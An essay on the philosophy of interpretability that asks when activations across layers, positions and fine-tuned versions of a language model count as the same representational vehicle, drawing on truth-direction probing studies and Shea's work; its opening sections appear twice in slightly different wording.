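# Sameness of representation in language models across layers, token positions and model versions

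## What is a representational vehicle in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Interpretability researchers study how these networks produce their outputs, and often explain what a model does by its representations. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement, and helps produce the model's output. Philosophers call the state the vehicle of the representation, and what it represents the content. Anyone who reports that a model "has a representation of truth", or that this representation survives further training, is counting vehicles, and so needs a rule for when two states are the same vehicle.

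Suppose a researcher feeds true and false statements to a model with 32 layers. At layer 20 she finds a direction in the model's activation space that separates the true statements from the false ones, and at layer 30 she finds a similar direction. The developer then trains the model further to make it a better assistant. She repeats the measurement and finds another direction, close to the earlier ones but not identical. Has she found one representation of truth, two, or three?

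Researchers sometimes describe a model as having many representations of truth and sometimes as having one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, searched each layer of a 32-layer Llama model separately and defined a truth direction for each, giving 32 directions for a single set of statements. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised body of text) and concluded that fine-tuning generally preserves "the internal representation of truthfulness", in the singular.

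### Layers, positions and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into text tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a vector, that is, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the Llama model above). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update at every position in the text and adds it to the vector already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this running sum as the residual stream. At position $i$ and layer $l$ it is

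$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention block, which gathers information from the current and earlier positions, and $f$ is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time.

The addition affects the researcher's count because whatever layer 20 adds to the stream is still part of the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. A similar direction at layer 30 may therefore be left over from layer 20, or later layers may have computed something new that happens to point the same way. Attention raises a similar question across token positions, since it can carry information about "Paris" to the full stop. A component that stays the same can also have less effect as other components grow, because the model rescales the stream before each block reads it.

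A direction is a line through the space of possible activation vectors along which researchers read or change some quantity. The usual tool for reading is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. Poulis and colleagues took the activation $h$ at the final full stop, where attention has had the chance to collect information from the whole sentence, subtracted the average activation $\mu$, and fitted a vector $w$ so that

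$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\left(w \cdot (h - \mu)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted $w$ is the truth direction of that layer. Du and colleagues used a plainer recipe and subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones. To compare two directions, researchers commonly compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

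Researchers can also use a direction to change what the model does. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs. Du and colleagues replaced $h$ with $h + \lambda t$, where $t$ is the truth direction and $\lambda$ is 1 or −1. This pushed the model's answer about a statement from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or the reverse.

Unlike probing, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose a property in advance. It is trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units in a large learned dictionary, and researchers then label each unit, or latent, by looking at the texts that activate it. Crosscoders extend the method to several layers or models at once. To make comparisons over the course of training, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at particular stages.

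### Vehicle and content, token and type

The distinction between vehicle and content comes from the philosophy of mind. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, describes vehicles as the events, processes or states that causally explain particular thoughts, and warns against inferring their properties from what they represent. The philosopher Iwan Williams explained the distinction to interpretability researchers in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, using the example of a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a neural network, candidate vehicles include the activations of single units, and regions or directions in activation space.

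It is not obvious which of these candidates is right, but the raw numbers can be ruled out. Ferrando and colleagues give the case of a linear network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then by a second. Rotating the intermediate vectors and building the reverse rotation into the second matrix changes the intermediate numbers but leaves every output the same. A vehicle that explains what the network does must therefore be something that such a rotation does not change. In this report, a vehicle is an internal state identified by non-semantic properties that matter to processing; the philosopher Nicholas Shea has worked out what that might involve. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that some vehicles are not sets of points in activation space and have to be identified through the operations that put the system into the representing state. Mallory,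 in *Representation in LLMs*, doubts that one answer will cover every case, since a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats.

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this makes the word meaningless. He offers four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the printing works, but what a traveller does with the map has nothing to do with ink, so the map represents only the streets.

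A successful probe is useful evidence, but only for the first condition. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well the wording of statements predicts their truth, without any access to a model, and found the result close to chance on most of the standard datasets. A probe that does much better on those datasets is therefore detecting something that the wording alone does not reveal. But only an intervention such as steering can show that the model uses it.

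Philosophers also distinguish tokens from types. A token is one occurrence at a particular place and time, and a type is the kind that several occurrences share. The word "level" has five letters if one counts tokens and three if one counts types. (Tokens in this sense are different from a language model's text tokens.) Each activation at one layer and position, in one run of the model, is a token, so an activation at layer 20 and one at layer 30 are different tokens. The researcher's question is whether they belong to the same type, and the answer depends on how one defines the types.

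Vehicle and content can vary independently, which gives four combinations. Two are fairly straightforward. Suppose a model processes "The city of Paris is in France" and later "The city of Rome is in Italy", and the activation at the full stop falls on the same side of one direction both times. This is naturally described as one type of vehicle with one content. When a chat model declines a request, its activations differ along a refusal direction. That direction and a truth direction are different vehicles with different contents.

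Different vehicles can also share a content, as the words "snow" and "Schnee" do. Hurley's example is geometrical reasoning, first about a figure in front of the thinker and then in imagination. Even if the subject matter is the same, the vehicles may differ, and she calls inferring otherwise a projection of sameness "from contents to vehicles". The researcher makes that inference if she concludes that the model has a single representation of truth because both her probes detect it. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distinction to limit what follows when a state taken from one model works inside another.

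The remaining combination is one vehicle with different contents. For example, the letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German. A possible case in a language model comes from the early layers that Poulis and colleagues examined. They trained probes on plain statements about cities ("The city of Paris is in France") and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. From layer 4 onward, the probes scored nearly 1 on plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

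One reading of this pattern is that a single direction stands for truth in plain sentences and for falsehood in negated ones. Another is that the direction has the same content in both, and that this content is something other than truth. For example, a direction that tracked only whether the city and the country belong together would produce the same pattern, because their belonging together makes a plain sentence true and a negated one false. Poulis and colleagues lean towards a reading of the second sort, in which probes at early layers pick up surface properties such as negation and the model has not yet computed truth at that depth. The probe scores fit both readings, and the second seems better to me only because it needs fewer contents.

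## What is a representational vehicle in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Interpretability researchers study how these networks arrive at their outputs, and often explain what a model does by its representations. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement, and helps determine the output. Philosophers call the state the vehicle of the representation, and what it represents the content. Anyone who reports that a model "has a representation of truth", or that this representation survives further training, needs a rule for when two states count as the same vehicle.

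Suppose a researcher feeds true and false statements to a model with 32 layers. At layer 20, she finds a direction in the model's internal space that separates the true statements from the false ones. She finds a similar direction at layer 30. The developer then trains the model further to make it a better assistant. When the researcher repeats the measurement, she finds another direction, close to the earlier ones but not identical. Has she found one representation of truth, two, or three?

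Researchers describe representations of truth in both the plural and the singular. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, searched each layer of a 32-layer Llama model separately and defined a truth direction for each, giving 32 directions for one set of statements. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised body of text) and concluded that fine-tuning generally preserves "the internal representation of truthfulness".

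### Layers, positions and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into text tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a vector, that is, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the Llama model above). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update at every position in the text and adds it to the vector already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this running sum as the residual stream. At position $i$ and layer $l$ it is

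$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention block, which gathers information from the current and earlier positions, and $f$ is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, it can be hard to tell how many representations to count. Whatever layer 20 adds is still part of the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. A similar direction at layer 30 may therefore be left over from layer 20, or later layers may have computed something new that points the same way. The same question arises across token positions, because attention can carry information about "Paris" to the full stop. Even a component that stays the same can have less effect in later layers, because the model rescales the stream before each block and other components may have grown.

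A direction is a line through the space of possible activation vectors along which researchers read or change some quantity. The usual tool for reading is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. Poulis and colleagues took the activation $h$ at the final full stop, where attention has had the chance to collect information from the whole sentence, subtracted the average activation $\mu$, and fitted a vector $w$ so that

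$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\left(w \cdot (h - \mu)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted $w$ is the truth direction of that layer. Du and colleagues used a plainer recipe and subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones. To compare two directions, researchers commonly compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

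Researchers can also use a direction to change what the model does. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs. Du and colleagues replaced $h$ with $h + \lambda t$, where $t$ is the truth direction and $\lambda$ is 1 or −1, which pushed the model's answer about a statement from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or back.

Unlike probing, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It learns to rebuild activations from a few units in a large dictionary, and researchers then label each unit, or latent, by looking at the texts that activate it. Crosscoders extend the method to several layers or models at once. Comparisons over the course of training use checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different stages.

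### Vehicle and content, token and type

The distinction between vehicle and content comes from the philosophy of mind. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, describes vehicles as the events, processes or states that causally explain particular thoughts, and warns against inferring their properties from what they represent. The philosopher Iwan Williams recommended the distinction to interpretability researchers in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* One example in the post is a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a neural network, candidate vehicles include single-unit activations, regions of activation space and directions in that space.

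A representational vehicle is an internal state identified by non-semantic properties that matter to processing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has worked out what that might involve. If the vehicle is to explain what the network does, it can't consist of the raw activation values, because these can change without affecting the output. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a purely linear network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then by a second. If we rotate the intermediate vectors and build the reverse rotation into the second matrix, the intermediate values change but every output stays the same. An explanatory vehicle has to survive such a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that some vehicles are not simply sets of points in activation space and have to be identified through the operations that put the system into the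 representing state. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, doubts that one answer will cover everything, since a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats.

A further question is whether a state represents anything at all. Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the word used this way no longer picks out anything useful, and proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the printing works, but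 it does not represent the ink, because nothing a traveller does with the map concerns ink.

A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well the wording of statements predicts their truth without any access to a model, and found the result close to chance on most of the truth datasets. A probe that does much better on those datasets is therefore detecting something that surface wording does not supply. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as steering.

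Philosophers also distinguish tokens from types. A token is one occurrence at a particular place and time, and a type is the kind that several occurrences share. The word "level" has five letters if one counts tokens and three if one counts types. (A language model's text tokens are a different thing.) Each activation at one layer and position, in one run of the model, is a token in the philosophical sense, so the activations at layers 20 and 30 are different tokens. Researchers want to know whether they belong to the same type, which depends on how one defines the types.

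Vehicle and content can vary independently, which gives four combinations, two of which are straightforward. Suppose a model processes "The city of Paris is in France" and later "The city of Rome is in Italy", and the activation at the full stop falls on the same side of one direction both times. We can naturally describe this as one type of vehicle with one content. A truth direction and a refusal direction, along which activations differ depending on whether a chat model declines a request, are different vehicles with different contents.

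Different vehicles can also have the same content, as the words "snow" and "Schnee" do. Hurley's example is geometrical reasoning, first about objects in front of the thinker and then in imagination. Even if the subject matter is the same in both cases, the vehicles may differ, and she calls inferring that they are the same a projection of sameness "from contents to vehicles". The researcher makes this inference if she concludes that the model has a single representation of truth because both of her probes detect truth. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distinction to limit what can be concluded when a state from one model works inside another.

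In the remaining combination, one vehicle has different contents. The letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German. The early layers of a language model that Poulis and colleagues examined may be another case. They trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, almost always ranking false statements above true ones.

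The probe scores alone fit two descriptions. A single direction may stand for truth in plain sentences and for falsehood in negated ones. Or it may stand for the same thing in both, such as whether the city and the country belong together, which coincides with truth only when the sentence has no "not". Poulis and colleagues lean towards the second sort of reading, on which probes at early layers pick up surface properties and the model has not yet computed truth there.

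Even within one layer, it can be unclear how many vehicles there are. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported in 2024 that truth occupies a plane with two directions, one that tracks truth whether or not the sentence contains a negation and one that flips with the negation. Poulis and colleagues traced both through the Llama model. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, where the earlier team had looked, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) adds that a single axis performs worse relative to a full probe as the share of facts that the model cannot produce increases. We cannot tell from the variance figures whether a plane of this kind is one vehicle with two dimensions or two separate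 vehicles.

### Three uses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers seldom speak of vehicles. They use the word "feature" too broadly, for both vehicles and their content. Iwan Williams collected examples from two influential papers. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues described features as parts of the network that weights connect to one another, and elsewhere as parts of a dog. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but also for directions in activation space. Ferrando and colleagues combine the two uses in one footnote, where they describe features as units of information in a model's activations that also represent properties of the input. Yetman uses "feature" only for the content.

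Many researchers also call the latents of a sparse autoencoder "features", which gives the word a third use. When researchers report that a model has some number of thousands of features, they may be counting latents, whose number they chose before training the autoencoder.

For the truth directions, the three uses of "feature" give different counts. If a feature is a content, the researcher has found one, truth. If it is a vehicle, she has found between one and three. If it is a latent, the number depends on the dictionary. A sentence such as "the truth feature appears at layer 12 and persists to the end" is therefore ambiguous. On the content reading, it requires only that some probe succeeds at each later layer. On the vehicle reading, it means that the same vehicle is present throughout, which successful probes at each layer do not establish, because each probe has its own fitted vector.

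A reader who replied to Williams's post thought another distinction was harder to maintain, between features identified by their local statistics and features identified by their effect on the whole computation. Probes find the first kind and steering tests for the second, so two researchers can agree that "feature" means the vehicle and still identify different features.

### What depends on the count

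Sameness of representation matters in practice to a developer who has trained a probe to flag false statements and wants to keep using it after the next round of fine-tuning. Du and colleagues tested whether this works by training probes on five sets of statements and applying them to a sixth. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the fully tuned Llama model classified that model's activations with 94.65 per cent accuracy, while a probe trained on the untuned base model reached 95.91 per cent on the same activations. Across all six sets, the base model's probe did between 2.29 points worse and 3.76 points better than the tuned model's own probe. The two probe directions are therefore interchangeable for classifying these simple statements as true or false.

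The similarity between two directions only partly predicts whether one can be reused in place of the other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives a correlation of 0.59 between the cosine similarity of two truth probes and how well one can replace the other on a new task. It also reports that a version of cosine similarity that accounts for how activations vary predicts reuse almost perfectly. One probe can therefore replace another even when their directions differ, or fail to when they are similar.

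Whether a base model's steering vector still works after fine-tuning depends on the vector. With the base model's truth direction, Du and colleagues achieved 90 per cent of the largest possible shift in the tuned model's answers about cities, against 88 per cent with the tuned model's own direction. The gap stayed within four points on the other sets. But fine-tuning changed the refusal direction, and the base model's version mostly failed to steer the tuned models. A developer who assumed that the refusal direction would carry over as the truth direction did could end up with a safety control that no longer works.

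One aim of interpretability is to list what a model represents, which requires a way to tell the entries apart. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder yields fewer, coarser units or more, finer ones depending on the experimenter's choices, with no principled basis for preferring one result. They suspect that part of the problem is the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists describe a neuron's firing at one level and the opening of its ion channels at another without asking which is the real mechanism, and interpretability researchers could likewise choose a decomposition by whether it helps them predict, explain or intervene.

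This argument is persuasive about how finely to divide a network. But not every count is a matter of taste, because once a researcher has chosen a level of detail and a purpose, she can test whether the base model's direction still serves the same function in the tuned model. The argument does rule out comparing inventories that follow different rules. If one team lists the directions at layers 20 and 30 separately and another merges them, the first team's longer list is not evidence that its model represents more.

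## What makes two internal states the same vehicle, according to philosophers?

To decide whether the researcher with three truth directions has found one vehicle or several, we need a rule for grouping internal states that isn't based only on what they represent. Nicholas Shea has worked on such a rule since his doctoral thesis. In its simplest form, the rule groups two states together if the network processes them in the same way. Most of the difficulty is in defining "in the same way".

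### Shea's four requirements

Two networks with the same architecture and the same training examples usually end up with quite different weights, because they start from different random values or meet the examples in a different order. A full list of the weights predicts exactly what each network will do, but it doesn't show what the two have in common that lets both get the answers right. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, therefore asked what a description of a network's vehicles would have to achieve, and set four requirements. The description should

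1. abstract away from particular activation patterns and weights;
2. capture some property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task;
3. carry over to other networks trained on the same problem;
4. help to explain how the network gets the right answers on inputs outside its training set.

The weights meet the second requirement but fail the first and third. A bare statement that both networks give the right answers meets the first and third but fails the second. The fourth requirement connects vehicles to content. A new input differs numerically from everything in the training set, so if the network still gets it right, and not by luck, the input must share some relevant property with the old ones. Shea argues that the network's internal states must then be tracking that property. *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea, 2007) uses his proposal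 about vehicles to defend the view that such networks have representations at all.

The obvious candidates for vehicles are single units. In the output layer of a classifier, each unit stands for one answer. Shea, for example, describes each output unit of NETtalk, a 1987 network that assigned sounds to written letters, as representing one phoneme. Researchers often interpret units in the hidden layers (those between input and output) in the same way, looking for a feature shared by the inputs that excite a given unit.

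Shea has several objections to assigning content to single units. A hidden unit often responds to a mix of different inputs, so its content becomes a long list joined by "or". On this reading, a pattern across the layer means the combination of what its units mean, so adding or removing one unit changes the content of every pattern. Units in different networks rarely match, and nothing about them explains success on new inputs. Finally, even a network with random weights has units that respond more to some inputs than to others, so the single-unit reading gives content to a network that has learned nothing. This last objection also applies to any newer tool that finds meaningful-looking units in an untrained network.

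### Clusters in activation space

Shea's own proposal is to treat each cluster of a layer's activations as a vehicle. The activation of a layer with $n$ units is a point in $n$-dimensional space. To look for clusters, one runs the training inputs through the trained network again and plots the points for those it classifies correctly. These points often form clusters. In NETtalk, one broad division of the hidden layer's activations separated vowels from consonants, although no output unit marked that distinction. A network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. New inputs often land in the existing clusters, which is how clusters are meant to satisfy the fourth requirement. Clusters also don't depend on how many units a layer has, so networks of different sizes can share them. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had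 denied that this was possible in a long dispute with Paul Churchland.

Why should closeness in this space matter? Once training has stopped, the weights are fixed, and the next layer's response can vary only with the activation it receives. Suppose that the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant and applies a simple function to each result. For two activations $h$ and $h'$, the constant cancels, and

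$$\lVert Wh - Wh' \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the most by which the weights can stretch any vector. Halving the distance between two activations halves the largest possible difference at this step. The converse doesn't hold. The weights can bring distant points together, and they have to if the network is to sort scattered inputs into the right answers. Shea claims only that closeness is the one route to similar treatment that the architecture guarantees, whatever the weights happen to be.

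This guarantee is limited because the stretch can be large. Suppose a unit in the next layer ignores the first of two inputs and multiplies the second by 10. It gives the same response, 0, to (0, 0) and (5, 0), but it gives 5 to (0, 0.5), which is ten times closer to (0, 0) than (5, 0) is. Grouping by raw distance would therefore pair (0, 0) with (0, 0.5), even though the unit responds to them differently.

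Shea anticipated the problem and suggested a refinement, "processing topography analysis", which measures the distance between two points by how differently they affect the next layer. He presents it as optional, but it looks necessary for a language model, because two activations in the residual stream can be close overall and still differ in a small component that a later layer depends on.

### One vehicle under two syntactic types

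In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) distinguishes vehicles from syntactic types, which his earlier work did not separate. His example is the printed word "barn", which names a farm building in English and means "child" in Swedish. The word is the same vehicle in both languages, but it falls under two syntactic types, because a syntactic type groups vehicles that a system processes in the same way, and English and Swedish use the word differently. Two states of the same syntactic type are guaranteed to have the same content (Shea sets aside words like "I"), while two occurrences of the same vehicle may differ in content.

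Shea's example from the brain is a firing pattern that represents a place when processing is set up one way and an episode from the animal's past when it is set up another way. In his 2018 terms, this is one vehicle under two syntactic types. But in 2007 he used "vehicle" for classes of internal entities that are "importantly alike for internal processing", which is close to what he now means by a syntactic type. By the 2007 wording, the same firing pattern counts as two vehicles, although nothing in the brain is different.

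The 2018 terms suit language models better than the 2007 terms, because an instruction at the start of a prompt can change how later layers use a state without changing the state very much. Suppose the same activation at a full stop leads to the answer "FALSE" when the prompt asks for a fact-check, and to a more fanciful next sentence when it asks for a story. A researcher using the 2018 terms can report that the vehicle stayed the same while its syntactic type changed. If she used the 2007 terms, she could only say "same" or "different", and readers wouldn't know which comparison she had made.

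### Vehicles and their realizers

A vehicle is also distinct from its realizer, the physical or numerical state that implements it, such as a pattern of firing or a particular list of 4,096 numbers. Drayson, in *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*, follows Shea's 2007 usage and concludes that if a system treats two such states alike, they realize the same vehicle. For example, if a computer chip treats every voltage below 1.4 volts as a 0, then 0.3 volts and 0.9 volts realize the same vehicle.

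Drayson argues against the philosopher Robert Rupert, who argued in 2011 that the mind contains a very large number of vehicles, many with the same content, and that the number of active vehicles helps to explain behaviour. One of his examples is face perception. When experimenters show a face to one eye and a colour-cancelling image to the other, people report seeing only a plain coloured field, and the brain's face area responds less than when they see the face. Rupert suggests that a stronger response consists of more face representations.

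Drayson answers with a dilemma. If the number of these representations alone explains the behaviour, exchanging one for another should make no difference. The system then treats them alike, and they are realizers of a single vehicle. If exchanging them does make a difference, they are distinct vehicles, but their different effects, rather than their number, explain the behaviour. Rupert's example of motor commands is a case of the second kind. When the brain sends a motor command, it also uses a copy of the command to simulate the result. Even if the two have the same content, as Rupert holds, they are distinct vehicles because the command moves the limb and the copy feeds the simulation.

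The dilemma works well when a system treats two states alike everywhere or nowhere, but a transformer may treat them alike in some places and not in others. Suppose that layers 20 and 30 each add a component along the same truth direction. The final step, which turns the residual stream into predictions, receives only the sum, so the two components are interchangeable there, although their total matters. Layer 25 receives the first component but not the second, so they aren't interchangeable for that layer. A claim that two states are treated alike therefore needs to specify which part of the system treats them alike.

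### Three reasons to think that vehicles are real

Shea gives three reasons to think that talk of vehicles is more than a convenient summary of how a system behaves. Each reason is something that real vehicles would explain. If such talk were only a summary, there would be no fact about how many vehicles a system has.

Real vehicles explain how a system does its task. Many procedures can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A system that reports which way a surface is moving might look up the answer in a table, or work out the colour and motion of small patches and then combine them. Only facts about its internal states can settle which procedure it uses.

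They also explain how errors spread. In the system that works from patches, a mistake about the colour of a patch will probably lead to a mistake about the motion of the whole surface. A mistake that arises when the patches are combined does not affect the patch colours, provided that processing runs in one direction only. This asymmetry would be hard to explain if representations were just a way of summarising behaviour. Interpretability researchers can look for the same pattern by altering an activation at one layer and checking whether later layers go wrong in a way that fits the content they assigned to it.

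Shea's third reason is that capacities tend to change piecemeal. Someone exploring a town learns its places one at a time, as we should expect if they are acquiring separate vehicles. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuned models, where the base model's truth direction still worked but its refusal direction mostly didn't. Two directions are weak evidence, but a summary of overall behaviour would have given no reason to expect one to survive without the other.

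All three explanations require a non-semantic sense in which the same representation can occur again. They don't settle what kind of thing recurs.

### Clusters, polytopes and directions

Some interpretability researchers have proposed polytopes as the basic units of description. Many neural networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, after which the output increases linearly with the input. Each unit creates a boundary in activation space between where it is off and where it is on. Together, these boundaries divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, no unit switches on or off, so the rest of the network acts on an activation $h$ as a single linear map, $Ah + c$.

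Clusters, polytopes and directions correspond to different meanings of "processed in the same way". Points in one cluster lead to similar results. The network applies the same operation to all points in one polytope, although the results may differ widely if the polytope is large. A direction groups changes rather than points. A step of a given length along it has the same effect wherever the step begins, as long as the network stays linear over that range.

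These groupings can differ even in a tiny network. Suppose the next layer has two units, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, y - 1)$. The activation (2, 0.5) produces (2, 0). Multiplying that activation by four gives (8, 2), which points in the same direction but produces (8, 1), because the second unit has switched on. The two activations are the same vehicle at different strengths if vehicles are directions, but different vehicles if vehicles are polytopes.

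Polytopes describe such a network exactly, but individual polytopes are too fine to serve as vehicles. A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, so 40 units allow more than a trillion. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the state of one unit, which often makes little difference, so a plausible vehicle would be a group of polytopes. Deciding which polytopes to group raises the original question of what makes two states the same vehicle. Many current language models, including the Llama family, also use smooth functions instead of sharp thresholds, so they have polytopes only approximately.

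The rescaling before each transformer block also creates a difficulty because it could move a state into another polytope for reasons unrelated to the component a researcher is studying. Rescaling doesn't change directions, which favours directions over polytopes in transformers, at least as a first description.

Treating directions rather than clusters as vehicles also changes how many vehicles we count. For Shea, a cluster has a complete content, namely that the present input has some property. If true and false statements form two clusters at layer 20, he would count two vehicles, one for "this is true" and one for "this is false". Someone who treats directions as vehicles would count one, a scale running from falsehood to truth.

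The two views are closer than this suggests. Shea allows a modest version of his proposal, in which the cluster centres are the basic vehicles and any other activation is a mixture of them. He adds that some clusters may be sums of others, and suggests principal components analysis, a standard way to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of points. Many sets of directions would rebuild the same points equally well, so he chooses between them by requiring that most of the selected components correspond to regions where actual inputs fall.

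He also proposed testing how the network's responses change when one component is removed from every activation, which resembles steering in reverse. If the activation for a hairy, docile pet is the sum of three components, then removing the one for docility should make the network respond as it does to pets that are merely hairy. Responses to inputs without that component should change little. The thesis makes this prediction but reports no result.

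Mallory argues that we shouldn't expect a single winner. A natural language contains words that refer to objects and sentences that state how things are, and nobody asks which of these is the real vehicle of meaning. In a transformer, he locates some content in directions and some in the distances between activations. Attention makes those distances usable. To decide how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, an attention head computes a score from both activations:

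$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weight matrices that the model has learned. The score depends on the pair, so neither activation has it alone. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress what they have processed into one vector and have no operation that compares two embeddings. In those networks the relation between two activations would exist, but nothing would exploit it, and so on his account it would not represent anything.

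Mallory also distinguishes what the weights store from what the activations carry as they pass through the model. He points out that the structure of some vehicles means nothing. For example, certain ways of numbering text tokens are purely nominal, so tokens with neighbouring numbers needn't be similar, just as neighbouring telephone numbers needn't belong to similar people.

Under Mallory's pluralism, we still have to ask what makes two vehicles the same, but separately for each kind of vehicle. For example, further training could preserve a direction but alter $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so that an attention head compares the same activations differently. A researcher who compared only the directions would miss the loss of the original relation between the activations.

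### Is the rule circular?

If the only way to say that a network processes two states alike were to say that it takes both to mean "true", then Shea's rule would rely on the contents that it was supposed to do without. The most direct way to avoid this is to swap the states. Let $F_c(a)$ be the model's output when state $a$ occurs in context $c$. Replace $a$ with $b$, run the model again, and say that it processes them in the same way if

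$$D\big(F_c(a), F_c(b)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every context } c \text{ in } C$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, such as two sets of probabilities for the next text token, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. Nothing in the formula mentions what $a$ or $b$ represents.

If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is zero, almost every activation will be in a class by itself, since nearly any change shifts the probabilities a little. If it is above zero, sameness may not be transitive. For example, state $a$ can differ from $b$ by $0.6\varepsilon$, and $b$ from $c$ by the same amount, while $a$ and $c$ differ by $1.2\varepsilon$. Then $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, but $a$ doesn't match $c$, so no division into types is consistent with all three results.

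This problem doesn't arise when the effects of the states fall into tight clumps with wide gaps between them, because two states then pass the swap test if and only if their effects are in the same clump. If the effects are spread evenly, as they might be along a direction that tracks degrees of confidence, the test can measure how similar the states are but not how many distinct vehicles there are.

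Shea's procedure does rely on content. He plots only the inputs that the network classifies correctly, and judging a classification correct requires interpreting the outputs. This is harmless because the person who trained the network, not the hidden states in question, determines what the outputs mean. In a language model's first stage of training, the correct output is the token that comes next in the text. Evan Tiffany had argued that identifying vehicles this way requires already having a theory of content. Shea replies that the inputs only show which internal similarities matter, and that one can then describe the clusters by their position alone.

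The second and more serious point is that the number of vehicles depends partly on the contents of the hidden states. In processing topography analysis, the researcher adjusts a threshold until the space divides into a "reasonable" number of regions. When deciding whether to merge or split clusters, she also has to consider their "putative contents", so that each cluster ends up with a fairly simple content. Shea accepts this and holds that accounts of vehicles and of content have to develop together. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but someone who has merged two clusters because both seemed to be about truth can't then cite the merged cluster as evidence that the network has a single representation of truth.

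In his 2018 book, Shea says that the task a system performs in its environment helps to determine which internal properties define its syntactic types, and that what counts as one vehicle for one task may count as several for another. The number of vehicles therefore depends on something outside the system, but the account is not circular, because a task is not the content of an internal state.

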